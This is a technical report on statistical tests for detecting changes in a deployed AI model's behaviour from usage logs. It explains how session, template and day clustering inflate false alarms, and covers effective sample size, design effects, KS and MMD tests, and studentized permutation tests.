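# Detecting Changes in a Deployed AI Model from Dependent Usage Logs: Effective Sample Size, Block Resampling and Mixing Times in Two-Sample Tests

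## Usage logs, behaviour scores and two-sample tests

A usage log is an operator's record of the messages people send to a deployed AI model and the model's replies. Operators compare logs from two periods to find out whether the model's behaviour has changed, for example whether it refuses more requests or writes longer answers than it did last month. They usually use a two-sample test, a statistical procedure for judging whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Standard tests assume that the observations are independent. Logged replies mostly are not, because one user writes several messages in a row and many users send the same prompt. If operators use a standard test anyway, they can conclude that the model's behaviour changed when it did not. Statisticians have long had corrections for dependent data in time series and surveys. Whether those corrections make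 a two-sample test reliable on a usage log depends partly on theory and partly on the properties of real logs.

### What a log contains

Each row of a log holds one exchange. This invented stretch has the usual fields, plus a score that the operator computed afterwards:

| Time | User | Session | Prompt | Reply | Model version | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:12 | u17 | s301 | How do I pick a lock? | declines | v4-0901 | 1 |
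| 09:00:40 | u52 | s302 | Translate this menu | translation | v4-0901 | 0 |
| 09:01:05 | u17 | s301 | It's my own shed | declines again | v4-0901 | 1 |
| 09:01:31 | u88 | s303 | Shorten this email | shorter email | v4-0901 | 0 |
| 09:02:10 | u90 | s304 | How do I pick a lock? | explains | v4-0901 | 0 |

A session is a run of consecutive exchanges between one user and the model. Sessions overlap in time, so the two exchanges in s301 are not on adjacent rows. The version field may not identify the model's weights, because a general name such as "latest" can point to different weights in different weeks. A pinned snapshot is a version served under an exact identifier, whose weights the provider does not intend to change.

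The last column is a behaviour score, a number computed from one reply. A refusal score has two possible values, length in words has thousands, and a rating from a judge model (a second AI model that grades the replies of the first) typically has five or ten. An operator can also turn the reply into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. Any score loses some information about the reply. For example, refusal scores and word counts would not change if a model began to give wrong answers in the same polite tone and at the same length.

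### Three reasons for a shift

For example, an operator compares two one-week windows, each with 20,000 replies in 4,000 sessions of five. The model refused 1,000 times in the first week (5.0%) and 1,120 times in the second (5.6%). The 120 extra refusals could come from the model, the traffic or the scorer.

To see why, write q(x) for the share of traffic that consists of prompt x, and r(s | x) for the probability that a reply to x gets score s. The distribution of scores in a window is then the response distribution averaged over prompts:

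P(s) = Σₓ q(x) · r(s | x)

Here x is everything the model received, including the operator's standing instructions and earlier exchanges in the session. The second factor depends on both how the model replies to x and how the scorer turns that reply into s. The operator cares about behavioural drift, which is a change in how the model replies to the same x. A test on the scores compares P between the two weeks, but P can also change for other reasons.

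Suppose the model refuses 41% of sensitive prompts and 1% of ordinary ones. If sensitive prompts make up 10% of the traffic, the overall refusal rate is 5.0%. If their share rises to 11.5%, the rate rises to 5.6% even though the model hasn't changed. The rate would also rise to 5.6% with steady traffic if the company behind the judge model updated it and the new judge mistook about six in every thousand answers for refusals. The operator can rule out a change in the judge by keeping the replies and scoring both weeks again with one frozen judge. Changed traffic is harder to rule out, and requires either adjusting for the mix of prompts or sending the model a fixed set of prompts.

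The literature on drift has terms for some of these changes, but they fit behaviour logs awkwardly. Alibi Detect's *Background*, an introduction to Seldon's open-source Python library, distinguishes covariate drift, in which the inputs X change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and outputs, P(Y | X), changes. In that setting Y is the true label, so concept drift means that the world has changed and the model has not. In a behaviour log the output is the model's reply, so a change in P(reply | prompt) is a change in the model.

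### The naive test

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that both windows have the same score distribution. *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (Choi and Kim, 2024) uses the standard setup, in which the two samples are independent draws from two distributions. A test has level α if it rejects the null with probability at most α whenever those distributions are equal. A rejection under a true null is a false alarm. Power is the probability of rejecting the null when the distributions differ, and it depends on how much they differ.

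Most tests report a p-value: the probability, under the null, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. The operator rejects when p falls below α, commonly 0.05. (A p-value of 0.01 does not mean a 1% chance that the model is unchanged. The calculation starts from the assumption that nothing changed.)

For refusals the natural statistic is the difference in proportions, divided by its standard error:

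z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[ p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of replies, and p the rate in the pooled data. In the example p is 5.3%, the standard error is 0.224 percentage points, and the gap of 0.6 points gives z of about 2.68. The two-sided p-value is about 0.007. If all 40,000 replies were independent and nothing had changed, a gap this wide would turn up in roughly seven comparisons out of a thousand. On the same assumption the test has reasonable power as well: a true rise from 5.0% to 5.6% would trigger it about three times in four.

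An operator who trusts this result opens an investigation. The trouble is the formula under the square root.

### How replies in a log depend on each other

The variance of a total is the sum of the individual variances plus twice the sum of the covariances over all pairs:

Var(Σ Xᵢ) = Σ Var(Xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

If replies are independent, every covariance is zero and the variance reduces to the p(1 − p)/n used in the z-test. A session of five contains ten pairs of replies, so each week of the example contains 40,000 pairs that share a session. If replies in the same session tend to have the same outcome, each pair adds a little variance that the formula leaves out, and the true standard error is larger than 0.224 points. If all five replies in a session always matched, the week would contain only 4,000 independent results, each recorded five times.

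For example, after the model refused a question about locks, user u17 asked again, and the second prompt included the first refusal as context. The same user may come back on Thursday with more questions about locks, so sessions from one user resemble each other too. Statisticians call a group of observations that are alike for such a reason a cluster. A log has several kinds of cluster at once, some nested inside others and some crossing.

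Prompt reuse also creates clusters. Users u17 and u90 have never met but sent the same prompt, perhaps because both saw the same video. Applications that put user input into a fixed template produce thousands of near-identical prompts. The model can reply differently to identical prompts, as it did to u17 and u90, but a prompt with a 60% chance of refusal has that chance each time it appears. If such a prompt circulates for two days and then disappears, it adds a cluster of refusals to one window.

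Time also produces dependence. For example, refusals might run high every evening, when different people are online. Autocorrelation is the correlation between values of one series a fixed number of steps apart, and that number is called the lag. But autocorrelation between neighbouring rows can be a poor guide to clustering within sessions. At 20,000 replies a week, the log gains about two rows a minute, and because sessions interleave, the row after a refusal often comes from a different user's session. Two series can look equally patternless in time order but differ greatly when the operator sorts them by session.

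Dependence between windows can make false alarms less likely. When the same steady users or template prompts appear in both weeks, the two refusal rates rise and fall together, so their difference varies less than it would between unrelated weeks. Dependence within a window typically makes the difference vary more, so the size of the net effect has to be measured.

### The KS, MMD and permutation tests

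A refusal rate is a single number. For a score with many values, such as length, an operator may want a test that reacts to any change of shape. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test takes the empirical distribution function of each window, F(s), which is the share of replies scoring s or less, and finds the largest vertical gap between the two:

D = maxₛ | F₁(s) − F₂(s) |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test calculates its p-value by counting the ways the two samples can be interleaved in order of size. If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, every interleaving is equally likely, whatever that distribution is, so the count gives the probability that chance alone produces a gap of D or more. When scores are clustered, the interleavings are no longer equally likely. For example, a user who wants essays gets five long replies in a row, and their scores are close together and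 all in the same window. Such clusters make large gaps more common than the count predicts. With 20,000 independent replies a week, D has to exceed only about 0.014 for a rejection at the 5% level, so even mild clustering can cause a false rejection.

The standard large-sample formula for the KS test also assumes that scores are continuous. On the refusal data, D is 0.006, the difference in proportions, and the formula gives a p-value of about 0.86, compared with 0.007 from the z-test. The KS p-value is larger because the formula allows for the largest gap over a continuous range of values, while a yes/no score has only one place where a gap can occur. The KS test therefore suits lengths but has little power to detect changes in refusals, and an operator should not take a p-value of 0.86 from it as evidence that the refusal rate is unchanged.

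Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) extends the comparison to embeddings. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, defined it as the largest difference in expectations between two distributions, over a certain class of smooth functions. In practice one chooses a kernel k, a function that is large when two replies are similar, and computes

MMD² = E k(X, X′) + E k(Y, Y′) − 2 E k(X, Y)

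where X and X′ are independent replies from the first window and Y and Y′ independent replies from the second. If replies resemble others from their own week more than they resemble replies from the other week, MMD² is positive. For a suitable kernel it is zero only when the distributions are equal. On a yes/no score it reduces to a multiple of the squared difference in proportions.

The usual unbiased estimate averages k over all pairs of different replies within each window, and over all pairs across the two. It leaves out the comparison of a reply with itself, which would inflate the within-window averages. But it keeps pairs from the same session, which are also more alike than pairs of independent replies. In the example, each reply is paired with 19,999 others in its own window, four of them from its own session, so about one within-window pair in five thousand comes from a single session.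 These few pairs matter because, when nothing has changed, the whole estimate is only of the order of one over the sample size. Their extra similarity therefore adds an amount no smaller than the noise against which the operator judges the estimate.

MMD also takes a lot of computation, with about 800 million pairs for the two weeks together. Choi and Kim study a faster version that replaces the kernel with random features and runs in linear time. They prove that, for any fixed number of features, the test detects some differences between distributions hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however much data arrives. They also prove that increasing the number of features with the sample size fixes this problem. Their guarantees are for independent samples.

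No simple formula gives the null distribution of MMD for finite samples, so practitioners mostly use a permutation test, which works with any statistic. The operator pools the 40,000 replies, deals them at random into two new "weeks" of 20,000, computes the statistic, and repeats this M times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + M)

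Adding the ones includes the real arrangement among the shuffles, so the smallest possible p-value from 999 shuffles is 0.001. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) proves that p-values of this form keep the false positive rate at or below the test's chosen level for any sample size, if the data are exchangeable under the null.

Data are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but replies in sessions are not. The first and second replies of s301 are correlated, while the first replies of s301 and s302 are not, and shuffling can put uncorrelated replies in the positions of correlated ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats exchangeability as the hypothesis that a permutation test examines. Under this interpretation, a small p-value from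 a log is correct evidence against exchangeability, but it doesn't help the operator, who already knew from the session column that the data were not exchangeable.

In the running example, a permutation test that shuffles single replies does not account for dependence, although it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The shuffling scatters each session over both weeks, and the shuffled differences in refusal rate have almost exactly the spread that the z-test assumes. The permutation p-value is about 0.008.

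### What drift-detection libraries assume

Few operators code these tests themselves. The KS test in many Python programs is SciPy's *ks_2samp*, whose documentation specifies "two independent samples" from a continuous distribution. Read narrowly, that phrase concerns only the relation between the two samples. The p-value needs independence within each as well, and the page contains no warning about it. (With 10,000 or more observations in either sample the function switches by default from an exact p-value to the large-sample formula, which has the same requirement.)

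Evidently AI's open-source monitoring library picks a default method by the size of the reference data. Up to 1,000 rows, it applies the KS test to numerical columns with more than five distinct values, a chi-squared test to columns with fewer, and a z-test on proportions "for independent samples" to two-valued columns. Above 1,000 rows, which includes the running example, it drops p-values and reports drift when a distance between the distributions reaches 0.1. The Jensen-Shannon distance, one option, runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.01 for refusal rates of 5.0% and 5.6%. Refusals would have to more than double to reach the threshold. The same two weeks can therefore produce a confident alarm or no alarm, depending on the default. The fixed threshold avoids the false alarms of an overconfident p-value, but it has no stated false alarm rate and doesn't account for dependence between replies.

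For raw text, Evidently trains a classifier to tell the two periods apart and reports drift if it does well enough on held-out data. If the split puts some replies from a session into training and the rest into validation, the classifier can learn that mentions of a particular shed come from week two, and so score above chance even if the model has not changed. Evidently's explanation of the method does not mention splitting by session.

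NannyML, another monitoring library, comes closest to correcting for dependence, though by accident. As NannyML's *Thresholds* explains, the library by default cuts the reference data into chunks, computes the drift measure on each, and alerts when a new chunk's value is more than three standard deviations from the mean of the reference values. If clustered sessions make the measure more variable, it also varies more across the reference chunks, so the limits widen. This works only if the chunks are long compared with the dependence and there are enough of them to estimate the standard deviation. With the ten reference chunks in NannyML's own tutorial, that estimate would be uncertain by about a quarter. The chi-squared test is an exception and still uses p-values, and NannyML's *Presenting Univariate Drift Detection Methods* does not discuss dependent observations.

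*Distribution Shift*, the guide to DataEval, a library aimed mainly at image models, describes a test that caps the sample size, n_eff, at 75 so that trivial differences in large batches don't become significant. Despite its name, n_eff does not correct for dependence, since 20,000 replies count as 75 whether they come from 20,000 people or from one. The guide's list of limitations includes oversized batches and unrepresentative reference data, but not dependence.

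Seldon's *Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for Alibi Detect, cautions that repeated tests on overlapping windows have correlated outcomes, which leaves the detector with an unknown false positive rate. Neither that page nor Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, the page for the library's KS detector, has a comparable caution about correlated observations within a single window.

Researchers have been more open than the manuals about what two-sample tests assume. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that hospitals should monitor predictive models with two-sample tests because these tests have explicit guarantees on error rates. A note under its table of candidate tests, which include the z, KS and MMD tests, says that all of them assume independent and identically distributed data. Cobb and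 Van Looveren, who were working at Seldon, wrote in *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) that departures from this assumption are "the norm rather than the exception". One of their examples is a surge of similar search queries after a news story. They observe that practitioners commonly respond by making their detectors less sensitive, and so miss changes that matter.

Alibi Detect now includes Seldon's *Context-Aware Maximum Mean Discrepancy* detector. The user names a context that may vary, such as the time of day or the topic, and the detector reports only differences that the context does not account for. Using the prompt as the context partly separates changes in the traffic from changes in the model. The detector helps less with clustering, because it still treats each observation, together with its context and its window, as an independent draw, so five replies from one session count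 as five separate pieces of evidence.

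## How dependence reduces the effective sample size

The z-test in the running example has a standard error of 0.224 percentage points, which is right only if all 40,000 replies are independent. If they are correlated, the operator can correct the standard error using the effective sample size, the usual measure of how much information the replies hold. *Effective sample size*, a page in the manual for the statistics package Stan, defines it as the number of independent samples with "the same estimation power" as the correlated ones. If a week of 20,000 replies has an effective sample size of 5,000, its refusal rate is as uncertain as a rate from 5,000 independent replies. Error falls with the square root of the sample size, so the true standard error is twice the one calculated by treating all 20,000 replies as independent.

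### Autocorrelated series

Suppose the scores X₁, …, Xₙ come from a stationary process, a random sequence whose joint distributions do not change when it shifts in time. Every score then has the same variance σ², and the correlation between two scores depends only on the lag k between them. Call this autocorrelation ρₖ. A sequence of length n has n − k pairs at lag k, each with covariance σ²ρₖ, so the sum over pairs in the general variance formula becomes a sum over lags. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

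Var(X̄) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/n) ρₖ]

where k runs from 1 to n − 1. For independent scores the bracket is 1. Otherwise the effective sample size is n divided by the bracket, which is the definition that Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, use for climate records. If the correlations die out over a stretch much shorter than the log, the k/n terms hardly matter, and n times the variance of the mean approaches the long-run variance, σ²(1 + 2 Σₖ ρₖ).

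The simplest model with autocorrelation is the first-order autoregressive series, or AR(1). Each value keeps a fraction r of the previous value's deviation from the mean μ and adds fresh noise:

Xₜ − μ = r (Xₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

The correlation at lag k is then rᵏ. The geometric series r + r² + r³ + … adds up to r/(1 − r), so in a long series the bracket comes to (1 + r)/(1 − r), and

n_eff = n (1 − r)/(1 + r)

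With r = 0.6, the bracket is 1.6/0.4 = 4, so the effective sample size is n/4. With r = 0.9, the effective sample size is about n/19. A negative r makes it larger than n, because a high value tends to precede a low one and their errors offset each other.

Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, describes this short formula as the de facto way of handling autocorrelation in climate science. It would often make almost no correction on a usage log in time order. Suppose that replies from the same session have a correlation of 0.3, and that other users' traffic spreads them over half an hour, or about 60 rows. If the session pairs are spread evenly over those 60 lags, the autocorrelation at each lag is only 0.01. The short formula uses only the lag-1 value and gives an effective sample size of about 19,600, while the full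 sum uses all 60 values and gives about 9,100.

Estimating the full sum of autocorrelations from the log works for sessions like these, but less well for users who come back on another day. Their replies are thousands of rows apart, so the sum includes thousands of estimated autocorrelations, and their combined errors exceed the quantity the operator wants. It is easier to use the log's session and user columns.

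### Sessions and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the correlation between two replies from the same cluster. Take a cluster of m replies. Its total has variance mσ² from the single replies, plus σ² · ICC for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs:

Var(cluster total) = mσ² · [1 + (m − 1) ICC]

If different clusters are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the overall mean is the naive variance multiplied by the same bracket. In 1965 the survey statistician Leslie Kish named this ratio of actual to naive variance the design effect. Survey researchers needed it because interviewing five people in one household costs less than visiting five households but provides less information.

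In the running example, m is 5, and we assume an ICC of 0.3 for refusals for illustration. Measured values from real logs come later in the report. With this ICC, if one reply in a session is a refusal, any other reply in that session has about a 34% chance of being one too, against 5% overall. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so each week's replies are equivalent to about 9,100 independent ones. The standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, from 0.224 to 0.332 points. The gap of 0.6 points now has a z of about 1.81 and a p-value of about 0.07, compared with 2.68 and 0.007 in the naive test.

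With that much dependence, a z-test that ignores it raises a false alarm in about 19% of comparisons at a nominal level of 5%. Correcting the standard error removes the excess false alarms but can't recover the information lost to dependence. The power to detect a true rise from 5.0% to 5.6% is about 44%, and the operator would need 2.2 times as many sessions to reach the power of about 75% given by the naive calculation.

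A cruder remedy is to keep only some of the data. For daily temperatures, Zwiers and von Storch describe keeping observations about five days apart and treating them as independent. For a log, the operator could keep one random reply from each session. That leaves 4,000 nearly independent replies a week, less than half the full data's effective sample size of 9,100.

Real sessions differ in length, so m should be the average size of the session containing a randomly chosen reply, Σmⱼ²/Σmⱼ. This replaces the mean session length because long sessions contribute more pairs of replies. If 2,000 sessions have one reply and 2,000 have nine, the mean is still five, but the weighted average is 8.2. The design effect rises to 3.16 and z falls to about 1.51. The correction matters a good deal for chat logs, where session lengths can vary widely. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) uses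 a corpus in which conversations with language models run from 5 to 507 exchanges.

The formula also implies that more traffic can raise the effective sample size only up to a limit. If the number of clusters K stays fixed while each one grows, that limit is K/ICC. This is a particular problem for days, because a one-week window has only seven. Suppose the refusal rate varies from day to day by about 0.7 percentage points, perhaps because of the news. The correlation between two replies from the same day is then only 0.001, which would be very hard to see in a plot. But each reply shares its day with 2,856 others, so days add about 2.9 to the design effect, more than sessions do. However many replies arrive on those seven days, their effective sample size can't exceed 7,000.

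### Prompt templates and shared clusters

Suppose now that every prompt in the log comes from one of 200 templates, and that users send each template 100 times a week. Some templates attract more refusals than others. A simple model splits each score into independent parts:

score = mean + session effect + template effect + remainder

Let the session effect account for 30% of the variance, the template effect for 2% and the remainder for 68%. Two replies that share only a template then have a correlation of 0.02, which corresponds to template refusal rates that vary around 5.3% with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The covariances add, so the design effect for one week's refusal rate is

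1 + 4 × 0.3 + 99 × 0.02 = 4.18

The weak template correlation adds more to the variance than the strong session correlation because it applies to 990,000 pairs a week, while only 40,000 pairs share a session. If the second week's logs used 200 new templates, the two weekly rates would be independent, and z for their difference would be about 1.31 (p about 0.19).

Most applications keep their templates from one week to the next, however. The variance of a difference is

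Var(p₂ − p₁) = Var(p₁) + Var(p₂) − 2 Cov(p₁, p₂)

If each template has the same effect and the same share of the traffic in both weeks, the template effects shift both rates by the same amount and cancel in the difference. They had contributed 100 × 0.02 = 2 to each week's variance, in units of the naive variance, so the design effect for the difference is 4.18 − 2 = 2.18. That brings z back to about 1.81, which is very slightly higher than it would be with no template effects, because the subtraction also removes the 2% of single-reply variance that the templates explain.

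An operator who corrects for clustering within each week but ignores the clusters that the weeks share would therefore overcorrect. Even the ordinary z-test, which ignores clustering, can understate the evidence for a change. For example, if templates explained half the variance and sessions none, the design effect for the difference would be 0.5.

The template effects cancel only if both conditions hold. If the shares change, so that half the templates fall from 150 uses to 50 and the other half rise from 50 to 150, half of the template variance remains, the design effect is 3.18 and z is about 1.50. Whether to count this extra variance depends on the question, because a shift towards templates that attract refusals changes the refusal rate but not the model. An operator who cares only about the model can compute the change in refusal rate for each template and average the 200 changes with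 fixed weights, so that the template effects cancel however the shares change.

The other condition, stable effects, can fail even if the model hasn't changed. For example, a template for summarizing the day's headlines has the same wording every week but very different contents. Its refusal rate this week is therefore a poor predictor of its rate next week, and the template behaves more like a new one each time.

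The effects of regular users cancel out, as those of templates do, to the extent that the users come back with similar requests. Weekday patterns also cancel out when both windows cover whole weeks, but the effect of a news story that breaks on one Tuesday does not.

### Comparing periods and randomising replies

An operator can also treat the comparison of two weeks as a correlation. Give every reply a label, 0 for the first week and 1 for the second. With equal windows, the difference in refusal rates is proportional to the covariance between the refusal score and the label. M. S. Bartlett worked out in 1935 how autocorrelation affects a correlation between two series. If both are AR(1) and unrelated to each other, with lag-1 autocorrelations rₓ and r_y, then

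n_eff = n (1 − rₓ r_y)/(1 + rₓ r_y)

The correction depends only on the product of the two series' autocorrelations. If either series is independent from one step to the next, the product is zero and the ordinary test needs no correction, even if the other series is strongly autocorrelated.

Schessl applies the formula to conversations with language models, and gives an example with 200 exchanges, a metric with autocorrelation 0.8 and a label with autocorrelation 0.33. The product of the autocorrelations is 0.264, which gives an effective sample size of about 116. For a correlation of 0.15 between metric and label, the correction raises the p-value from 0.034 to 0.11. If the label's autocorrelation were 1, the effective sample size would be 22 and the p-value about 0.50.

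A week label changes only once in 40,000 rows, so its lag-1 autocorrelation is about 0.9999 and Bartlett's formula nearly reduces to n(1 − r)/(1 + r), the formula for a mean. Schessl notes that an autocorrelation of exactly 1 is only an algebraic limit, since no stationary series that varies over time can have it. But one can get the same answer directly. In the variance of a difference of means, the covariance between two replies is added if they have the same label and subtracted if they have different labels. Nearby replies almost always belong to the same week, so nearly all of their covariance is added.

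Suppose the operator still has the old version of the model and tosses a coin for each reply to decide whether the old or the new version answers. About half of the pairs of replies within sessions then have different labels. These pairs contribute negative terms to the variance of the difference, which on average cancel the positive terms from pairs with the same label. A gap of 0.6 points between two groups of 20,000 replies would have a z of about 2.68 even with a session correlation of 0.3. If the two versions behave identically, the labels are only coin tosses, so a permutation test that reshuffles them is also valid, unlike one that reshuffles week labels.

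This doesn't help an operator who has only last month's log, and within a conversation, one version's replies can affect the other's scores. When the old version refuses and the new one answers the follow-up, the new version has the refusal in its context and may imitate it. Assigning whole sessions to one version avoids this but gives all five replies the same label, so the design effect returns to 2.2. Session assignment still removes most of the variance from templates, days and news, because both versions receive the same traffic.

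Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, show the role of the product in brain scans. They correlated the activity of one brain region with that of 114 regions in a different person's brain, so any significant correlation was a false alarm. A test that ignored autocorrelation found about 40 significant correlations, while a test with their own correction, which extends Bartlett's, found three. The correction barely changed z for a region with almost no autocorrelation but reduced it sharply for a strongly autocorrelated region.

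Afyouni and colleagues also note that Bartlett's formula assumes the two series are unrelated. That assumption holds under the null hypothesis, so it does no harm in a test, but an operator who has found a change and wants a confidence interval for its size needs a different variance. A more important problem for usage logs, as Schessl points out, is that an average of lag-1 autocorrelations within conversations misses the differences in typical level between conversations. Those differences are much of what the ICC measures in a usage log.

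### Different statistics, different effective sample sizes

These results all concern a mean, but a KS test compares whole distribution functions. The empirical distribution function at a score s, F(s), is the mean of a yes/no variable that equals 1 when a reply scores s or less. Each s gives a different variable with its own autocorrelations, which generally differ from those of the scores.

In a Gaussian series, if two values have correlation ρₖ, the indicators of whether each lies below the median have correlation (2/π) arcsin ρₖ. At r = 0.6, neighbouring scores have correlation 0.6 but their median indicators have correlation 0.41, because the indicator discards how far a score lies from the median. Summing over all lags gives a variance factor of 2.98, so the effective sample size is about n/3 for the distribution function at the median, compared with n/4 for the mean. Indicators for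 thresholds further from the median are even more weakly correlated.

Second moments lose less than means as well. Bretherton and colleagues (1999), in *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field*, give the effective sample size for a variance as n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²). The same 20,000 scores are therefore worth several different numbers of independent ones:

| Quantity (Gaussian AR(1) series, r = 0.6) | Share of n that remains | Effective size for n = 20,000 |
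|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25% | 5,000 |
| Distribution function at the median | 34% | 6,700 |
| Variance | 47% | 9,400 |
| Distribution function at the 95th percentile | 48% | 9,600 |

The order of the four effective sample sizes could easily differ in a real log. If a small group of users always asks for essays and everyone else's reply lengths are unpredictable, dependence is strongest in the upper tail, so the 95th percentile would have the smallest effective sample size.

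### The null distributions of KS and MMD

For independent data, the null distribution of the KS gap D is the same for every continuous score. *A Higher-Order Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* (2019) gives its large-sample form, in which D multiplied by √(n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) is distributed like the largest absolute value of a Brownian bridge. This is a random curve that starts and ends at zero, with covariance F(s)(1 − F(t)) between points s ≤ t.

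Dependence replaces that covariance with a sum over all lags, positive and negative:

H(s, t) = Σₖ Cov(1{X₀ ≤ s}, 1{Xₖ ≤ t})

If H is a constant multiple of the Brownian bridge's covariance, dividing n by that constant corrects the test. This happens in special cases, such as when two replies from a session have identical scores with probability 0.3 and are otherwise independent. Every point of the distribution function then has the same design effect, 2.2, and a KS test with n/2.2 is correct in large samples. In general, the multiple varies from point to point, as in the table above, and so does the correlation between points. *Goodness-of-Fit tests with Dependent Observations* (2011), which compares one sample with a fixed distribution, states that no general method gives the distribution of the largest gap for an arbitrary H.

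The same paper solves the case in which dependence makes the whole empirical distribution function move mostly in one pattern, such as sliding left or right as a block. The largest gap then behaves like the absolute value of a single Gaussian variable. Its 5% critical value is 2.9 times its median, compared with 1.6 times for the maximum absolute value of a Brownian bridge. Changing n scales the critical value and the median by the same factor and does not change their ratio, so no effective sample size can turn one distribution into the other.

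Lanzante's simulated critical values for AR(1) series fit this account. In tests at the 5% level, they are closer to the values from n(1 − r)/(1 + r) than to the uncorrected ones, but for less extreme gaps they are closer to the uncorrected ones. Near the 5% level, the formula tends to overcorrect. With r = 0.6 and 20,000 scores in each window, the uncorrected KS threshold is 0.014. The formula gives an effective sample size of n/4, which doubles the threshold to 0.027, while the n/3 that applies at the median would give 0.023. An operator who uses the n/4 threshold gets fewer false alarms than the nominal level allows and misses some real changes.

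MMD has a related problem, which is easiest to see on refusals. With the kernel k(x, y) = xy, the unbiased estimate of MMD² equals the squared difference in refusal rates minus v, the naive estimate of the variance of the difference. If the replies are independent and nothing has changed, the estimate behaves like v(Z² − 1), where Z is a standard normal variable, and averages zero. With a design effect D, it behaves like v(D·Z² − 1), so dependence raises the average from zero to v(D − 1) and multiplies the spread by D.

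For D = 2.2, the 5% threshold rises from 2.8v to 7.4v. The observed value in the running example is about 6.2v, so it is significant under the first threshold but not the second, which matches the results of the two z-tests.

On embeddings, the null distribution is a weighted sum of many such terms, one for each pattern of variation that the kernel can detect, and each pattern has its own design effect. People tend to stay on one topic for a whole session, so patterns related to topic may have large design effects, while patterns related to how the model opens its replies may have design effects near 1. Dependence can also make the terms correlated. *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests* (2014) reports that permutation tests produce too many false positives on time series. It changes the resampling procedure and does not adjust n.

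### The objection of Thiébaux and Zwiers

According to Lanzante, atmospheric scientists began using the effective sample size in 1977 to adjust tests of means. In 1984 Jean Thiébaux and Francis Zwiers objected that the concept was nebulous and warned against using it in statistical tests in general. Zwiers and von Storch repeated the objection in 1993. An effective sample size corrects the standard error of one particular statistic. A different statistic needs a different correction, so the number is not a count of the independent observations in a dataset.

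The table above confirms their point. Displaying one effective sample size for a usage log on a dashboard, and using it in a z-test on refusals, a KS test on lengths and an MMD test on embeddings, would be the mistake they described. Even for refusals alone, the design effect was 4.18 for one week's rate and 2.18 for the difference between two weeks with the same templates.

Bretherton and colleagues in effect answer the objection by keeping the concept of effective sample size but distinguishing two kinds, one "of order 1" for means and one "of order 2" for variances and correlations. This seems sufficient for any statistic with a single variance to correct, such as a difference in refusal rates. It doesn't extend to KS or MMD, because dependence also changes the shape of their null distributions. For the KS test, Lanzante abandons the adjustment and recommends new critical values simulated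 from a model of the dependence.

The effective sample size was also hard to estimate in practice. When Thiébaux and Zwiers put every sample autocorrelation straight into the formula, the estimates were so erratic that the tests performed very poorly. Cutting off the sum at a fixed lag helped, and fitting a simple time-series model helped more. Zwiers and von Storch simplify further and estimate only the lag-1 autocorrelation. They recommend the adjusted test when the effective sample size, summed over both samples, exceeds about 30, and other tests below that. Guemas, Auger and Doblas-Reyes (2014), in *Hypothesis testing for autocorrelated short climate time series*, accept that the formula can be proved under certain assumptions but consider it unreliable in practice, partly because it relies on estimated autocorrelations.

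How much this worry applies to usage logs depends on which clusters contribute most of the variance. If sessions do, an operator with 4,000 sessions a week can estimate the correlation within sessions quite precisely, and the effective sample size is in the thousands. If days do, the operator has to estimate a variance from seven values, like a climatologist with a short record.

Zwiers and von Storch suggest that, without a good estimate of the effective sample size, one can assume a value that is surely too small and see whether the test still rejects. One can also calculate how much dependence would overturn a rejection. The naive z of 2.68 stays above 1.96 only if the design effect is below 1.87. With sessions of five, that requires a within-session correlation below about 0.22, even if no other clusters matter.

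## Resampling blocks, sessions and users

An effective sample size can correct the standard error of a refusal rate, but it isn't enough for a KS or MMD test, because dependence also changes the shape of the test's null distribution. Resampling approximates that distribution without a formula, by building artificial versions of the log and computing the statistic on each. This works only if the artificial logs are as dependent as the real one, so the most important choice is what to resample.

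### Why shuffling single replies fails

Two replies from the same session almost always fall in the same week, so their covariance adds to the variance of the difference between weeks. Shuffling individual replies puts about half of these pairs in different weeks, where their covariance reduces the variance instead, and the two effects cancel on average. In the running example, with a session correlation of 0.3, the true standard error is 0.332 percentage points, but the shuffled differences have a standard deviation of 0.224. The null distribution is therefore too narrow by a factor of √2.2, the square root of the design effect.

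Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series*, prove a large-sample version of this result for trends. Their test statistic is the slope from regressing the scores on their positions in the series. For a stationary series with no trend, the suitably scaled slope has variance τ²/12, where τ² is the long-run variance. The shuffled slopes have variance σ²/12, where σ² is the variance of a single score. Their ratio, τ²/σ², is again the design effect.

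### Studentized permutation tests

One remedy is to keep the shuffling but studentize the statistic, which means dividing it by an estimate of its standard error. Romano and Tirlea estimate the long-run variance as the sample variance plus twice the sum of the first b sample autocovariances, and recompute it after every shuffle. The estimate approaches τ² on the real series and σ² on a shuffled series, because shuffling removes the dependence. Each slope is therefore divided by the right standard error, so both ratios approach a standard normal distribution and the permutation test has the correct level in large samples. If the scores are independent, the level is exact at any sample size.

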